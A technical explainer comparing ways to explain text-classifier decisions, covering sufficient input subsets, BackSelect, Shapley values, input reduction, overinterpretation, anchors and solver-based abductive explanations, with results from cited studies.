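Another of their classifiers rates a beer by adding up its scores for appearance, smell and taste and capping the total at 1. In the review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", *amazing* is worth 1, *good* 0.6 and *bad* −0.6, so the total is 1.

The sufficient subset is {*amazing*, *appearance*}. It leaves out the smell and the taste, although the classifier counted both, because they cancel out. The SIS-collection has no second subset that would include them, since the remaining text, "a good smell, a bad taste", scores 0. A brewer who saw only the SIS would not know that the classifier had detected a complaint about the taste.

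The Shapley values include the missing words: *amazing* 0.52, *good* 0.40, *bad* −0.23, *smell* 0.15, *appearance* 0.12 and *taste* 0.03. But they are hard to interpret. The negative value for *bad* shows that something counted against the beer, but the values for *good* and *bad* differ in size, so a reader can't see that the two words cancel exactly. *Smell* also looks five times as important as *taste*, although the classifier treats all aspects equally.

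Leave-one-out is clearer here. Masking *good* reduces the total to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the good smell was necessary for the top score. Masking *bad* leaves the score at 1, because the total rises to 1.6 but is capped at 1.

Real texts often contain words that count against the classifier's decision, and a sufficient subset will normally omit them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) shows a review whose rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", gets a higher probability of positive sentiment than the full text. The BackSelect sweep can reveal the words that count against a decision, because the score rises when the search masks one. Printing these words next to the SIS is useful.

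Masking can also create false evidence, in a different way for each kind of explanation. The beer classifiers attach each opinion word to the nearest aspect word. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", a classifier that rates only smell returns −0.3, and the sufficient subset is {*peculiar*, *smell*}. The Shapley values are −0.14 for *horrible* and −0.13 for *peculiar*, as if both described the smell. This happens because the classifier attaches *horrible* to *smell* in every copy that masks *Tastes*. Replacing *horrible* with *amazing* changes the Shapley value of *peculiar* to −0.27, although the classifier gives the smell the same score.

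Sufficient subsets don't distinguish the two uses of *amazing* in "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" when the classifier rates only taste. *Tastes* is sufficient with either *amazing*, because masking *smell* makes the second one modify *Tastes*. Shapley values do distinguish them, at 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

With this classifier, BackSelect can return the wrong pair of words. If it breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, it masks *The*, then *smell*, then the first *amazing*, and the score stays at 1 each time. This leaves *Tastes* and the second *amazing*, which describes the smell. The leave-one-out scores from the first step reveal the mistake, because masking the first *amazing* in the full text drops the score to 0, while masking the second leaves it at 1.

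### The beer-review experiment

The film and beer examples are invented. In 2018, Carter and colleagues compared the methods on a real network, the LSTM that predicts aroma ratings, which they had trained on 70,000 reviews. For the comparison, they took 994 other reviews with sentence-level annotations and used the ones that the LSTM predicted to be positive.

Carter and colleagues repeated the earlier aroma comparison for appearance and palate. FindSIS again added words in each method's order until the rating reached 0.85. The table gives the median rationale length as a percentage of the text, with the longest in brackets.

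| Source of the order | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackSelect | 3.9 (17.3) | 2.6 (10.6) | 2.4 (13.7) |
| Leave-one-out | 5.1 (18.3) | 3.0 (14.9) | 2.8 (11.8) |
| LIME | 7.2 (84.0) | 3.7 (98.2) | 3.0 (57.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 (89.7) | 3.7 (89.3) | 3.2 (56.1) |

BackSelect has the shortest median rationale on all three tasks, but the size of its lead varies. For aroma, the rationales from LIME and integrated gradients are nearly twice as long. For palate, the gap between BackSelect and the worst method is 0.8% of the text, or about one word in a 150-word review. BackSelect's advantage is clearer in the worst cases, where LIME and integrated gradients needed more than half of the text on all three tasks.

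The aroma results also show why adding the individually strongest words is inefficient. The median drop in rating from masking one word was 0.021 for leave-one-out rationales and 0.011 for SISs. Leave-one-out chose words with larger individual effects but still needed more of them, probably because evidence was repeated, which a fixed order handles badly.

In a second version of the test, Carter and colleagues limited each attribution method to the number of words in the SIS for the same review, or to the median SIS length if the review had several. The resulting rationales often fell well short of 0.85.

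### Why the test favours direct search

The test favors short subsets that keep the score high under a particular mask. BackSelect searches for such subsets using the same score and mask. The other methods were designed for different purposes, so they could do worse on this test even if they served those purposes perfectly.

Two details of the set-up made the test harder for integrated gradients and LIME. Integrated gradients scores each of the 100 numbers in a word's embedding, and Carter and colleagues added up the absolute values of these scores. This discards the sign, so a word that is strong evidence against a good aroma can rank near the top, and FindSIS then adds it early. LIME ranked the words by deleting them from the text, but the test replaced missing words with the mean embedding. Leave-one-out used the same mask as the test, which may partly explain why it came closest to BackSelect.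 BackSelect also made far more calls to the network than leave-one-out, and the experiment didn't include Shapley values.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, turn this bias into a general argument. If a metric defines what makes an explanation good, one can search directly for the explanation that scores best, instead of inventing a method and hoping it scores well. One can also invent a metric that ranks any given method first. For example, leave-one-out is by definition the best method on a test that masks only the top-ranked word and checks whether the decision changes.

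They tried this with a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Their beam search looked for the ranking of words with the best difference between the two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over every possible number of words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
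| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Direct search scores best, as expected. LIME does better than leave-one-out on both scores, the reverse of the beer result. The network, the texts and the way of removing words all differ from the beer experiment, so this comparison doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. It suggests, though, that LIME's weak results on beer reviews shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method is weak in general.

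Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that direct search merely exploits the metric it optimises. Their search also did well on average on several metrics it hadn't optimised, and it was competitive in tests where they knew which features should matter. These results weaken the objection that the beer test was unfair, but they don't remove it, because their search optimised comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency, and SIS doesn't optimise comprehensiveness.

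Any method that checks sufficiency as it runs can also beat an attribution method at sufficiency fairly easily. Even random search beat LIME in the results from Hase and colleagues given earlier.

### Comparisons on transformers from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared SIS with attribution methods on a transformer classifier. The closest is Bassan and colleagues' BERT experiment, which compared SIS only with other methods for finding sufficient subsets. The average SIS took up 22.6% of a film review and 12.7% of an SNLI sentence pair. The film-review average is far above the median of 3.9% for aroma, but the texts, network and threshold differed, so it isn't clear that transformers need longer subsets.

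Recent comparisons rank attribution methods differently. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks* found that exact Shapley values and SHAP did consistently well on text classification, and that gradient methods did less well. *LIME-LLM* (2026) changes LIME by replacing words with fluent alternatives from a language model, and tests the result on sentiment, hate speech and grammar. On sentiment, LIME-LLM reached a ROC-AUC of 0.681 and integrated gradients reached 0.665. ROC-AUC measures ranking quality, and a random ranking scores 0.5. LIME-LLM beat ordinary LIME by 34%, which puts LIME at about 0.51, and it also beat a version of SHAP.

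However, to keep its replacements fluent, the language model often changes whole phrases, which, according to the paper, spreads the attribution over more words. That would be a drawback for anyone looking for a short rationale.

### Choosing a method and combining them

SIS suits a reader who wants to know which few words would have been enough for the prediction. If a filter blocks an email, an SIS can show that *free prize* alone gets it blocked. SIS is also the better choice for finding faults, such as a classifier that uses *delicious* as evidence about aroma, because it shows how few words are enough for the decision.

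Leave-one-out suits a writer who wants to know whether removing one particular word would change the result, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing two together. Shapley values suit someone who needs to divide a score among all the words, including those that count against the decision, or to compare a word's average influence across many texts. They poorly predict the effect of one specific edit. LIME and integrated gradients are mainly ways to get a similar overview with less computation, and integrated gradients can miss evidence that was available but didn't set the score, as it did with *not bad*.

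Camburu and colleagues suggest using both kinds of explanation. For "good, it was actually nice", the subset {*nice*} shows that *nice* is enough, and the Shapley value of 0.3 for *good* shows that the classifier would have used *good* in other circumstances. For the beer with the bad taste, the subset shows that the appearance was enough for the top score, and the Shapley values show that the smell and taste moved the score in opposite directions.

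Words on which the two methods disagree are worth checking. A word outside the collection with a high Shapley value may be spare evidence, like *good*, and running SIS again at a lower threshold can test this. A word inside an SIS with a low Shapley value may be there only because of masking, like the second *amazing*. It may also be a legitimate part of a combination, like *very* in *very good*, so a low value alone is not a reason to discard it.

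For short texts, or longer ones divided into about 12 sentences, it is practical to compute both sufficient subsets and attribution scores. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, and the classifier's scores on these are enough to find every sufficient subset, including the smallest, and to calculate the leave-one-out scores and exact Shapley values.

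## Testing whether a short rationale can be trusted

A subset can satisfy f(x_S) ≥ τ and still mean nothing to a person. *Smell*, *amazing* and *wonderful* are an understandable reason for a high aroma rating, but some networks make confident predictions from much stranger fragments. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a network a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The network's answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", was correct, with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question down to the single word *did*, the answer stayed the same and the confidence rose to 0.91.

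### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues found this example with *input reduction*. Like BackSelect, it repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the original prediction. They estimated each word's importance from gradients, which led to the same choices as testing the effect of leaving out each word in turn. They used a beam search of width five to look for the shortest text that kept the prediction.

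Unlike the SIS search, input reduction deletes words instead of masking them. It also stops when the next deletion would change the prediction, so it can't find a smaller subset if the score would recover after further deletions. It requires only that the label or answer stay the same, whatever its probability. For example, one network classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a sentence about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The word *dancing* alone kept that label, but the confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706, so *dancing* would not be sufficient at τ = 0.85.

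Feng and colleagues ran experiments on SQuAD (questions about a paragraph), SNLI (pairs of sentences) and VQA (questions about a picture). They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. If at least one word always remained, at least half of the shortened SNLI sentences must have been a single word.

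They then took 200 correctly answered examples from each task. One group of crowd workers answered the original questions and another answered the reduced ones. In a second test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and chose the better shortened version.

| Task | People's score, original → reduced | Preferred the reduced text to the random one |
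|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 → 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 → 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 → 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 → 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 → 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. People did much worse on most of the reduced texts, while the networks gave the same answers as before. The exception is the neutral class in SNLI, probably because "neutral" is a natural answer when a sentence has lost most of its words.

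Feng and colleagues describe the preferences as almost fifty-fifty. That is fair for SQuAD, where 200 single judgements would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, but the 61.6% for VQA is probably above chance, so the fragments were probably not equally meaningless in every task.

The networks in these tasks also had other input. The word *did* is not sufficient by itself, because the network still had the whole paragraph. An SIS search over the question would return no words if the paragraph alone reached τ. Input reduction has no such check, so it can't distinguish a network that uses *did* as evidence from one that barely uses the question. The problem may extend to ordinary text classification, since Feng and colleagues mention similar results for sentiment analysis.

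### Overconfidence or a faithful explanation

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Networks are trained to give high probabilities to the right labels on complete texts, but not to lower their confidence when a text stops making sense. They found that versions of the SQuAD network saved earlier in training behaved in much the same way, which suggests that too much training was not the cause. If overconfidence is the explanation, a fragment's high score reveals little about how the network handled the full text.

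The fragment may instead be a faithful explanation of a network that relies on strange evidence. In their study of image classifiers, Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of the input that mean nothing to people. In one photograph of a pizza, for instance, the sufficient pixels were mostly the edge of the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations could hide this problem.

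One of the SQuAD examples fits this second reading. A paragraph gave the practice sites of two American football teams, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed *Broncos* first, and the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Only one word was missing, so the strangeness of the text probably doesn't explain the high confidence. More likely, the network was hardly using the team's name in the full question either. Asking the full question about the other team would test this.

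Carter and colleagues tested whether meaningless subsets reflect real patterns in the data by training new networks on them. They ran BackSelect on every CIFAR-10 image, kept the last 5% of pixels and set the rest to zero. They then trained the networks on these sparse images, with the true labels, and tested them on sparse versions of the test images. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

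| Network | Full images | 5% of pixels from BackSelect | 5% of pixels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people classified 100 of the 5% images and got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the same design trained on full images.

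Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns, because a second network could not have learned to classify new images from the first network's overconfidence. This is a good argument that overconfidence isn't the whole explanation, but BackSelect chooses pixels using the first network's prediction on the full image, so the choice of pixels can give the second network information about that prediction.

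Suppose a classifier labels 95% of beer reviews correctly, and a program keeps only *the* from reviews the classifier calls positive and only *a* from those it calls negative. A new classifier trained on these single words would also be right 95% of the time, although neither article is evidence about the beer. Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by selecting pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, so the selection could still reveal the true label, but only when the first network had predicted it correctly.

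A control could measure this leak by tossing a coin for each text, running BackSelect for a positive decision on heads and a negative one on tails, and training a new classifier to recover the toss from the words kept. The toss is independent of the text, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the selection.

### What the image result means for text

Most words mean something on their own, unlike single pixels, and the beer subsets are short and mostly readable. A result about 5% of an image's pixels therefore doesn't imply that 5% of a review's words will be meaningless. But the idea that models learn real but irrelevant patterns also applies to text. Feng and colleagues note that SNLI's second sentences contain enough accidental regularities to train a classifier that is never given the first sentence.

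Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the closest text counterpart to the retraining experiment in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* They trained models on SISs for tasks such as searching for code and spotting duplicate bug reports, and trained BERT and two similar models on general language tasks. In one example, the SIS search reduced the query "Read a text file line by line" to the fragments *red* and *lin*. They report that models trained on the subsets generally scored within about 10% of models trained on complete data, and conclude that these models overinterpret too.

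The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In the same study, masking 80% of the input without any search also reduced performance little. For example, the accuracy of one duplicate-report detector fell from 0.96 to 0.89. If random words do nearly as well, the SIS result may show only that the task is easy or the texts are repetitive. The selected pixels in the image experiment were interesting because random pixels did about 40 points worse. The 10% figure is also slightly too favorable, since one code-search system's success rate within its first five results fell from 0.82 to 0.69 with 80% masking.

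### Comparison with sentences that people marked

Carter and colleagues treated the sentences that annotators had marked as being about aroma as a rival rationale, and measured how well they preserved the LSTM's score:

QHS = f(x_S) − f(x),

where S contains every word in the marked sentences. QHS stands for the quality of human-selected sentences, and it is the ERASER sufficiency score with the sign reversed. For the review in the first section whose marked sentences were insufficient, it is about −0.31.

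QHS varied widely across the reviews, and the marked sentences often failed to preserve the classifier's decision. The SIS lay inside the marked sentences more often when QHS was high. The correlation was 0.49, so this overlap is associated with about a quarter of the variation in QHS (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

This correlation partly follows from the definition of an SIS. If the marked sentences contain an SIS, they contain words that are enough for the decision by themselves, so the score will be high unless the other words in those sentences count against the decision. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the SIS search is consistent with the LSTM's behaviour than that the LSTM processes reviews as people do.

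If a review's marked sentences score at least τ and contain the SIS, the annotators marked at least one piece of evidence that is sufficient for the model's prediction. If they score at least τ but the SIS lies elsewhere, the model has more than one basis for its prediction, and the rest of the collection may include the one the annotators marked. If they score below τ, either the prediction depends on something the annotators thought irrelevant, or the masks themselves lowered the score. Rescoring with another mask can help separate these two causes.

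Interpreting overlap also requires knowing how often it would happen by chance. If the marked sentences make up a fifth of a review, three random words will all fall inside them about 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If 30% of three-word SISs fell entirely inside them, that would be far above chance.

### Five checks on a rationale

No single test can show that a short rationale is trustworthy, but five checks cover most of the ways it can mislead.

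| Check | If the rationale passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mask | The score doesn't depend on one particular stand-in | The mask supplied part of the evidence |
| Compare with random subsets of equal length | These particular words matter | Almost any fragment is enough, so the choice of words explains little |
| Put the words into other texts | They also count as evidence among ordinary words | They work only among masks, or the other texts outweigh them |
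| Retrain on subsets | The subsets predict labels on new texts, though the selection may have helped | The patterns may be peculiar to the first model |
| Ask people | Readers can tell which decision the words support | Any evidence in the words is not evidence that people recognise |

The first three checks concern the classifier, and the last concerns people. If a rationale passes the first three but people can't make sense of it, the classifier probably relies on those words, and the training data or the model should be examined. A rationale that people find convincing but that fails the first three is convincing only by accident and should not go into a report.

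**Changing the mask**, as described earlier, is most informative when done over many texts, because one can then report the share of SISs that still reach τ. It is also useful to test deleting the words outside the SIS, as in input reduction, because the resulting input contains no masks.

**Random subsets** are also quick to score. If none of 200 random subsets reaches τ, the true share of subsets that do is probably below about 1.5%. But beating random subsets is weak evidence, because BackSelect has tried thousands of subsets and kept a good one. A fairer comparison runs the same search on text that shouldn't support the prediction. For aroma, one could run BackSelect on only the sentences that annotators marked as being about appearance. If it often finds equally short subsets that reach τ, the network either needs very little evidence or treats praise for a beer's looks as evidence about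 its smell.

**Other texts** used for testing should be ones that the classifier doesn't already score strongly. For the beer LSTM, these could be 100 reviews with predicted ratings between 0.45 and 0.85. A tester could insert *smell*, *amazing* and *wonderful* into each review at the same positions as in the original, overwriting the words there, and count how many predictions reach 0.85. The tester would then repeat this with three random words from the original review. This check comes closest to deciding between the two readings of a meaningless subset. If *did* had no effect in complete questions, its high score on its own would suggest that the classifier is overconfident.

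**Retraining** tests the dataset more than it tests any one rationale, and it takes a lot of computation. Running BackSelect once on each of the 70,000 beer reviews used for training, at about 150 words each, would require scoring roughly 790 million inputs. Masking each word once and ranking the words by the result would require about 10 million. The experiment also needs a control group trained on random subsets and, ideally, the coin-toss control.

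Tests with people work best when one group reads the full texts and another reads the shortened ones, as in the study by Feng and colleagues, so that nobody judging a shortened text remembers the original. Letting people answer "can't tell" also helps. Otherwise, they have to guess, and a guess can look like understanding when one class is the natural choice for a fragment.

### Training models to need better evidence

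Feng and colleagues tried to cure the overconfidence by fine-tuning their networks, which means training them a little further. They collected the reduced texts from the training data and maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

where the first sum covers ordinary texts x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the reduced texts x̃. H is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The weight λ was 0.001 or 0.0001, depending on the task. The network thus learns to stay accurate on full texts and to be unsure about fragments.

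| Task | Accuracy on full texts | Words left after reduction | People's score on reduced texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 27.7 → 32.4 (entailment), 52.7 → 50.5 (neutral), 60.6 → 63.9 (contradiction) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The Tesla question now shrank to *spend Astor money on?* instead of *did*, with a confidence of 0.52. On SQuAD, people preferred the reduced text to a random one 62.8% of the time, up from 53.7%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths had no such effect, so the improvement depended on training the networks on the fragments that had fooled them.

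The benefit was large for SQuAD and small for SNLI, where people's scores on the neutral class fell slightly. Even on SQuAD, people scored 51.6, far below the 80.6 they reached with full questions. The method also conflicts with training on masked text, which teaches a classifier to keep the original label when few words remain. Someone who uses both would need to decide which fragments contain enough evidence to justify a label.

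Carter and colleagues tried two other remedies on images. The first was an *ensemble*, which averages the raw outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 95.2% for the individual networks. On a version of the test set with noise, blur and other damage, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.0%. The ensemble's SISs were larger than those of its members.

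The second remedy, *input dropout*, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. The changes in accuracy, in per cent, were:

| Network | Ordinary test images | Damaged test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 75.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 → 94.2 | 75.1 → 80.4 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 → 91.1 | 74.1 → 80.4 |

SISs also grew here. Carter and colleagues take larger SISs as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people classified images more accurately when they saw 30% or 50% of the pixels than when they saw 5%. But those subsets came from the same network, and each larger one contained everything in the smaller ones, so the result doesn't show that a larger SIS from a different model is easier to understand.

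An ensemble can lengthen an SIS without improving it. Suppose three text classifiers each respond to a different meaningless word. Each classifier's log-odds are 3 (a probability of 0.95) when its word is present and −1 when it isn't. With τ = 0.85, one word is enough for each classifier alone. If the ensemble averages the three log-odds, one word gives a probability of 0.58, two give 0.84 and all three give 0.95, so its SIS has three meaningless words instead of one.

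There is better evidence that, within one model, SIS size is related to whether a prediction is correct. Misclassified images had smaller SISs than correctly classified ones at every threshold tested. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally make the subsets larger. The same comparison would be easy to make for text, using labelled data. If the same pattern appears, an unusually short SIS would be a reason to have a person check the decision.

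Input dropout for text would mask a random fifth of the words. That leaves about 120 words of a 150-word review, so the classifier would still not be trained on texts with only six words left. Li and colleagues recommend ensembling for language models as well, along with masking whole words during pretraining, but the case for both remedies in text is less developed than the case for entropy fine-tuning.

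### Do current language models still do this?

No published study seems to have run input reduction or the SIS search on a leading language model from 2025 or 2026 and asked people about the results. Three recent studies address related questions in different ways.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) suggests that current models need most of a question. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmark questions with words removed by part of speech. The mildest filter removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. A stricter one left only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the strictest left at most 15 nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, in some cases to below 10%.

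A fixed filter, though, isn't tailored to the words that a particular model relies on. With only 5% of the pixels left, the CIFAR-10 networks also failed when those pixels were random, getting about 10% of images right, which is chance. They got 92% to 95% right when BackSelect chose the pixels. A model can therefore fail under a fixed filter even though a search would find a short, strange subset that is enough for its prediction.

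Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used delta debugging to search for removable text in a prompt's worked example. The prompt asked models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. On average, they could remove 65.3% of the example's characters and the model still produced the expected formulas for two test requests. The share ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The text that had to stay was mostly labels and logical expressions, while ordinary sentences could be removed. The test requests were never shortened, so the result shows that much of the example was redundant, but not that the models could produce the expected formulas from part of a request.

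*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) removed the question and left only the answer choices. All 12 models tested did better than chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on grade-school science questions. Some of the written reasoning relied on shallow cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, chose *car engine* because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the right answer with *gas stove*, the model chose wrongly.

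In other cases, the models inferred the missing question. On the science questions, when a model tried this and answered correctly, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success on part of an input is not always a flaw. They could not rule out that the questions had appeared in the models' training data, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

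This possibility complicates both readings of a strange SIS. A capable language model may reach τ on a few words because it can guess the kind of text they came from, as a person might guess that *creme brulee brulee* came from an enthusiastic review. The prompt may also force it to choose a label when it would otherwise object that the text is incomplete. One way to test for this is to add *cannot tell* to the allowed answers and include its probability in the score:

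f(x) = P(*positive*) / (P(*positive*) + P(*negative*) + P(*cannot tell*)).

If the same few words still reach the threshold τ when the model can abstain, the forced choice does not explain why the subset was so short. If the score drops below τ and a new search returns a longer subset, the first subset was sufficient partly because the model could not abstain.

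## Finding subsets that hold whatever the other words are

Suppose a classifier gives *very good* a score of 0.90 and τ is 0.7. With *very* masked, *good* scores 0.80, so {*good*} is sufficient. But if *not* replaces *very*, the score drops to 0.10. An SIS guarantees the decision only when the mask replaces the missing words, and rescoring it with a second mask tests only one more replacement. Other methods require the decision to hold under most replacements, or under every allowed one. Subsets that meet this requirement are harder to find and can be much longer.

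### From one replacement to all of them

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, replaces the words outside S at random many times. The *precision* of S is the probability that the resulting text z keeps the decision, and it must reach a chosen level 1 − δ:

Pr[ f(z) ≥ τ | z_S = x_S ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here z_S = x_S means z has the original words at the positions in S. The usual definition requires the predicted class to stay the same, which is equivalent if f is the originally predicted class's lead over the highest-scoring other class and τ is 0.

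In the example, suppose *very* is randomly replaced with *really* 60% of the time, *quite* 35% and *not* 5%, and only *not* brings the score below 0.7. The subset {*good*} then has a precision of 0.95, so it qualifies if the required precision is 0.9, but not if it is 0.99.

The greedy search starts with no fixed words. It uses samples to estimate the precision after adding each candidate word, and keeps adding words until the precision is high enough. It also favours sets with high *coverage*, meaning that many of the random texts contain the set's words in the same positions. These sets tend to be short, because fixing another word can never raise coverage.

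Sampling can miss rare replacements. If *not* came up once in 1,000 draws on average, a sample of 200 draws would miss it 82% of the time, and {*good*} would then appear to have perfect precision.

Probabilistic sufficient explanations use the same inequality but sample the missing words from a model of the data, given the words that stay. Before *good*, such a model would often sample *very* or *not* and hardly ever *screenplay*. The classifier therefore scores texts similar to its training data, which largely avoids the problem of strange masked inputs.

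The data model can also distort the explanation. Suppose *not* comes before *good* in 5% of reviews, but in only 1% of reviews that also contain *delicious*. Adding *delicious* to {*good*} raises the precision from 0.95 to 0.99, even if the classifier ignores *delicious*. The word enters the explanation because it helps predict whether *not* is present, whereas an SIS can't contain a word that the classifier ignores.

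An abductive explanation allows no exceptions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for a set S that fixes the prediction:

f(z) ≥ τ for every allowed z with z_S = x_S.

These methods translate the network into equations and inequalities. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies them all, agrees with x on S and gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that no such input exists, S fixes the prediction. In the example, {*good*} fails if *not* is an allowed replacement, however rare it is.

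With ten alternatives for each of 140 free words, there are 11^140 possible texts, or about 10^146. That is far too many to list, so the solver has to check whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Why one pass of deletions is enough

The abductive condition is monotone, meaning that if fixing the words in S guarantees the prediction, fixing more words guarantees it too. To prove this, let A(S) be the set of all allowed texts that agree with x on S, and let T contain S. Any text that agrees with x on T also agrees with it on S, so A(T) is a subset of A(S). If every text in A(S) receives the same prediction as x, so does every text in A(T).

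This argument fails for masking because x_S and x_T are different texts, and the score of one does not determine the score of the other. This is why *good* could be sufficient in *good not bad* while *good* and *not* together were insufficient.

Monotonicity makes the simple one-pass search reliable. The search frees each word in turn, and fixes it again if some allowed replacement of the free words now changes the prediction.

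In the example *very good film*, *very* can be replaced by *really* or *not*, *good* by *fine* or *dull*, and *film* by *movie* or *show*. The decision fails whenever *not* or *dull* appears. Freeing *very* allows *not good film*, so *very* stays fixed. Freeing *good* allows *very dull film*, so *good* stays fixed too. Freeing *film* allows only *movie* or *show* in its place, and the decision holds with either. After three checks, the result is {*very*, *good*}.

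No word in the final set S can be removed. If the search fixed word i again when the fixed set was T, then T without i had failed the check. Later steps only free more words, so S without i is part of T without i. By monotonicity, if S without i fixed the prediction, T without i would have passed the check. Removing several words can't work either, for the same reason as with a monotone classifier. S is therefore subset-minimal, and finding it takes one check per word. The same pass doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal result with masked sufficiency.

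The high-probability conditions aren't monotone, because fixing another word can lower the precision. Suppose that in *good slow funny*, the word *slow* hurts the score unless *funny* is there. When only *good* is fixed, most random replacements for *slow* are harmless, and the precision may be 0.95. If *slow* is fixed too, the decision depends on the last word, so the precision may fall to 0.3.

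The order of deletions still affects the size of the subset. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) changes each pixel of an image on its own, measures how far the network's confidence falls, and then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. For handwritten digits, this left an average of 181 pixels fixed, compared with 294 in random order. Leave-one-out scores could supply such an order for words.

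### How hard it is to find the smallest subset

Finding a smallest subset can take far more computation than finding a subset-minimal one. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues makes one solver call per feature to find a subset-minimal one, but in the worst case it needs an exponential number of calls to find a smallest one.

Bassan and colleagues proved how hard it is to find the smallest subset for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

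| Condition | Finding a smallest subset |
|---|---|
| One fixed mask | NP-complete |
| High probability over replacements | NP^PP-hard |
| Every replacement within a region | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check. When the other words are masked, checking that a subset is sufficient takes one run of the network. As far as anyone knows, problems in the other two classes are harder, because even checking one candidate is difficult. Sampling can quickly estimate a candidate's precision, but it doesn't give the exact value.

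Finding a nearly smallest subset is also hard in the worst case. For a text of n words, Bassan and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a masked subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. The whole text is always within a factor of n, so a fast method could guarantee little more than returning the whole text does. These results explain why BackSelect has no guarantee about length, but they concern the worst inputs and networks, so they don't predict how it does on ordinary reviews.

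### Optimal robust explanations for text

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, applied abductive explanations to text classifiers. Allowing unlimited replacements usually makes these explanations useless. If a free word can move anywhere in embedding space, some position will probably change the prediction, and the only safe choice is then to fix every word. Even small movements can have this effect. When each embedding could move by just 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review.

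They therefore limit the replacements in one of two ways. An *ε-ball* allows every point within a distance ε of the word's embedding. A *k-nearest-neighbour box* takes the k words with the closest embeddings and allows, in each dimension, every value from the lowest among those words to the highest. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most experiments because k is easier to interpret than ε and the checks ran faster.

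The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. A proof for the box covers all k real words, but the explanation may need extra words just to rule out those points.

The result also depends on the embedding. La Malfa and colleagues trained theirs on the sentiment task, which moves words with similar sentiment closer together, so the neighbours of *good* are likely to be other words of praise. Whether {*good*} passes in *very good* depends on whether *not* is among the k nearest neighbours of *very*. The subset is therefore guaranteed to hold only when the other words are replaced by their k nearest neighbours.

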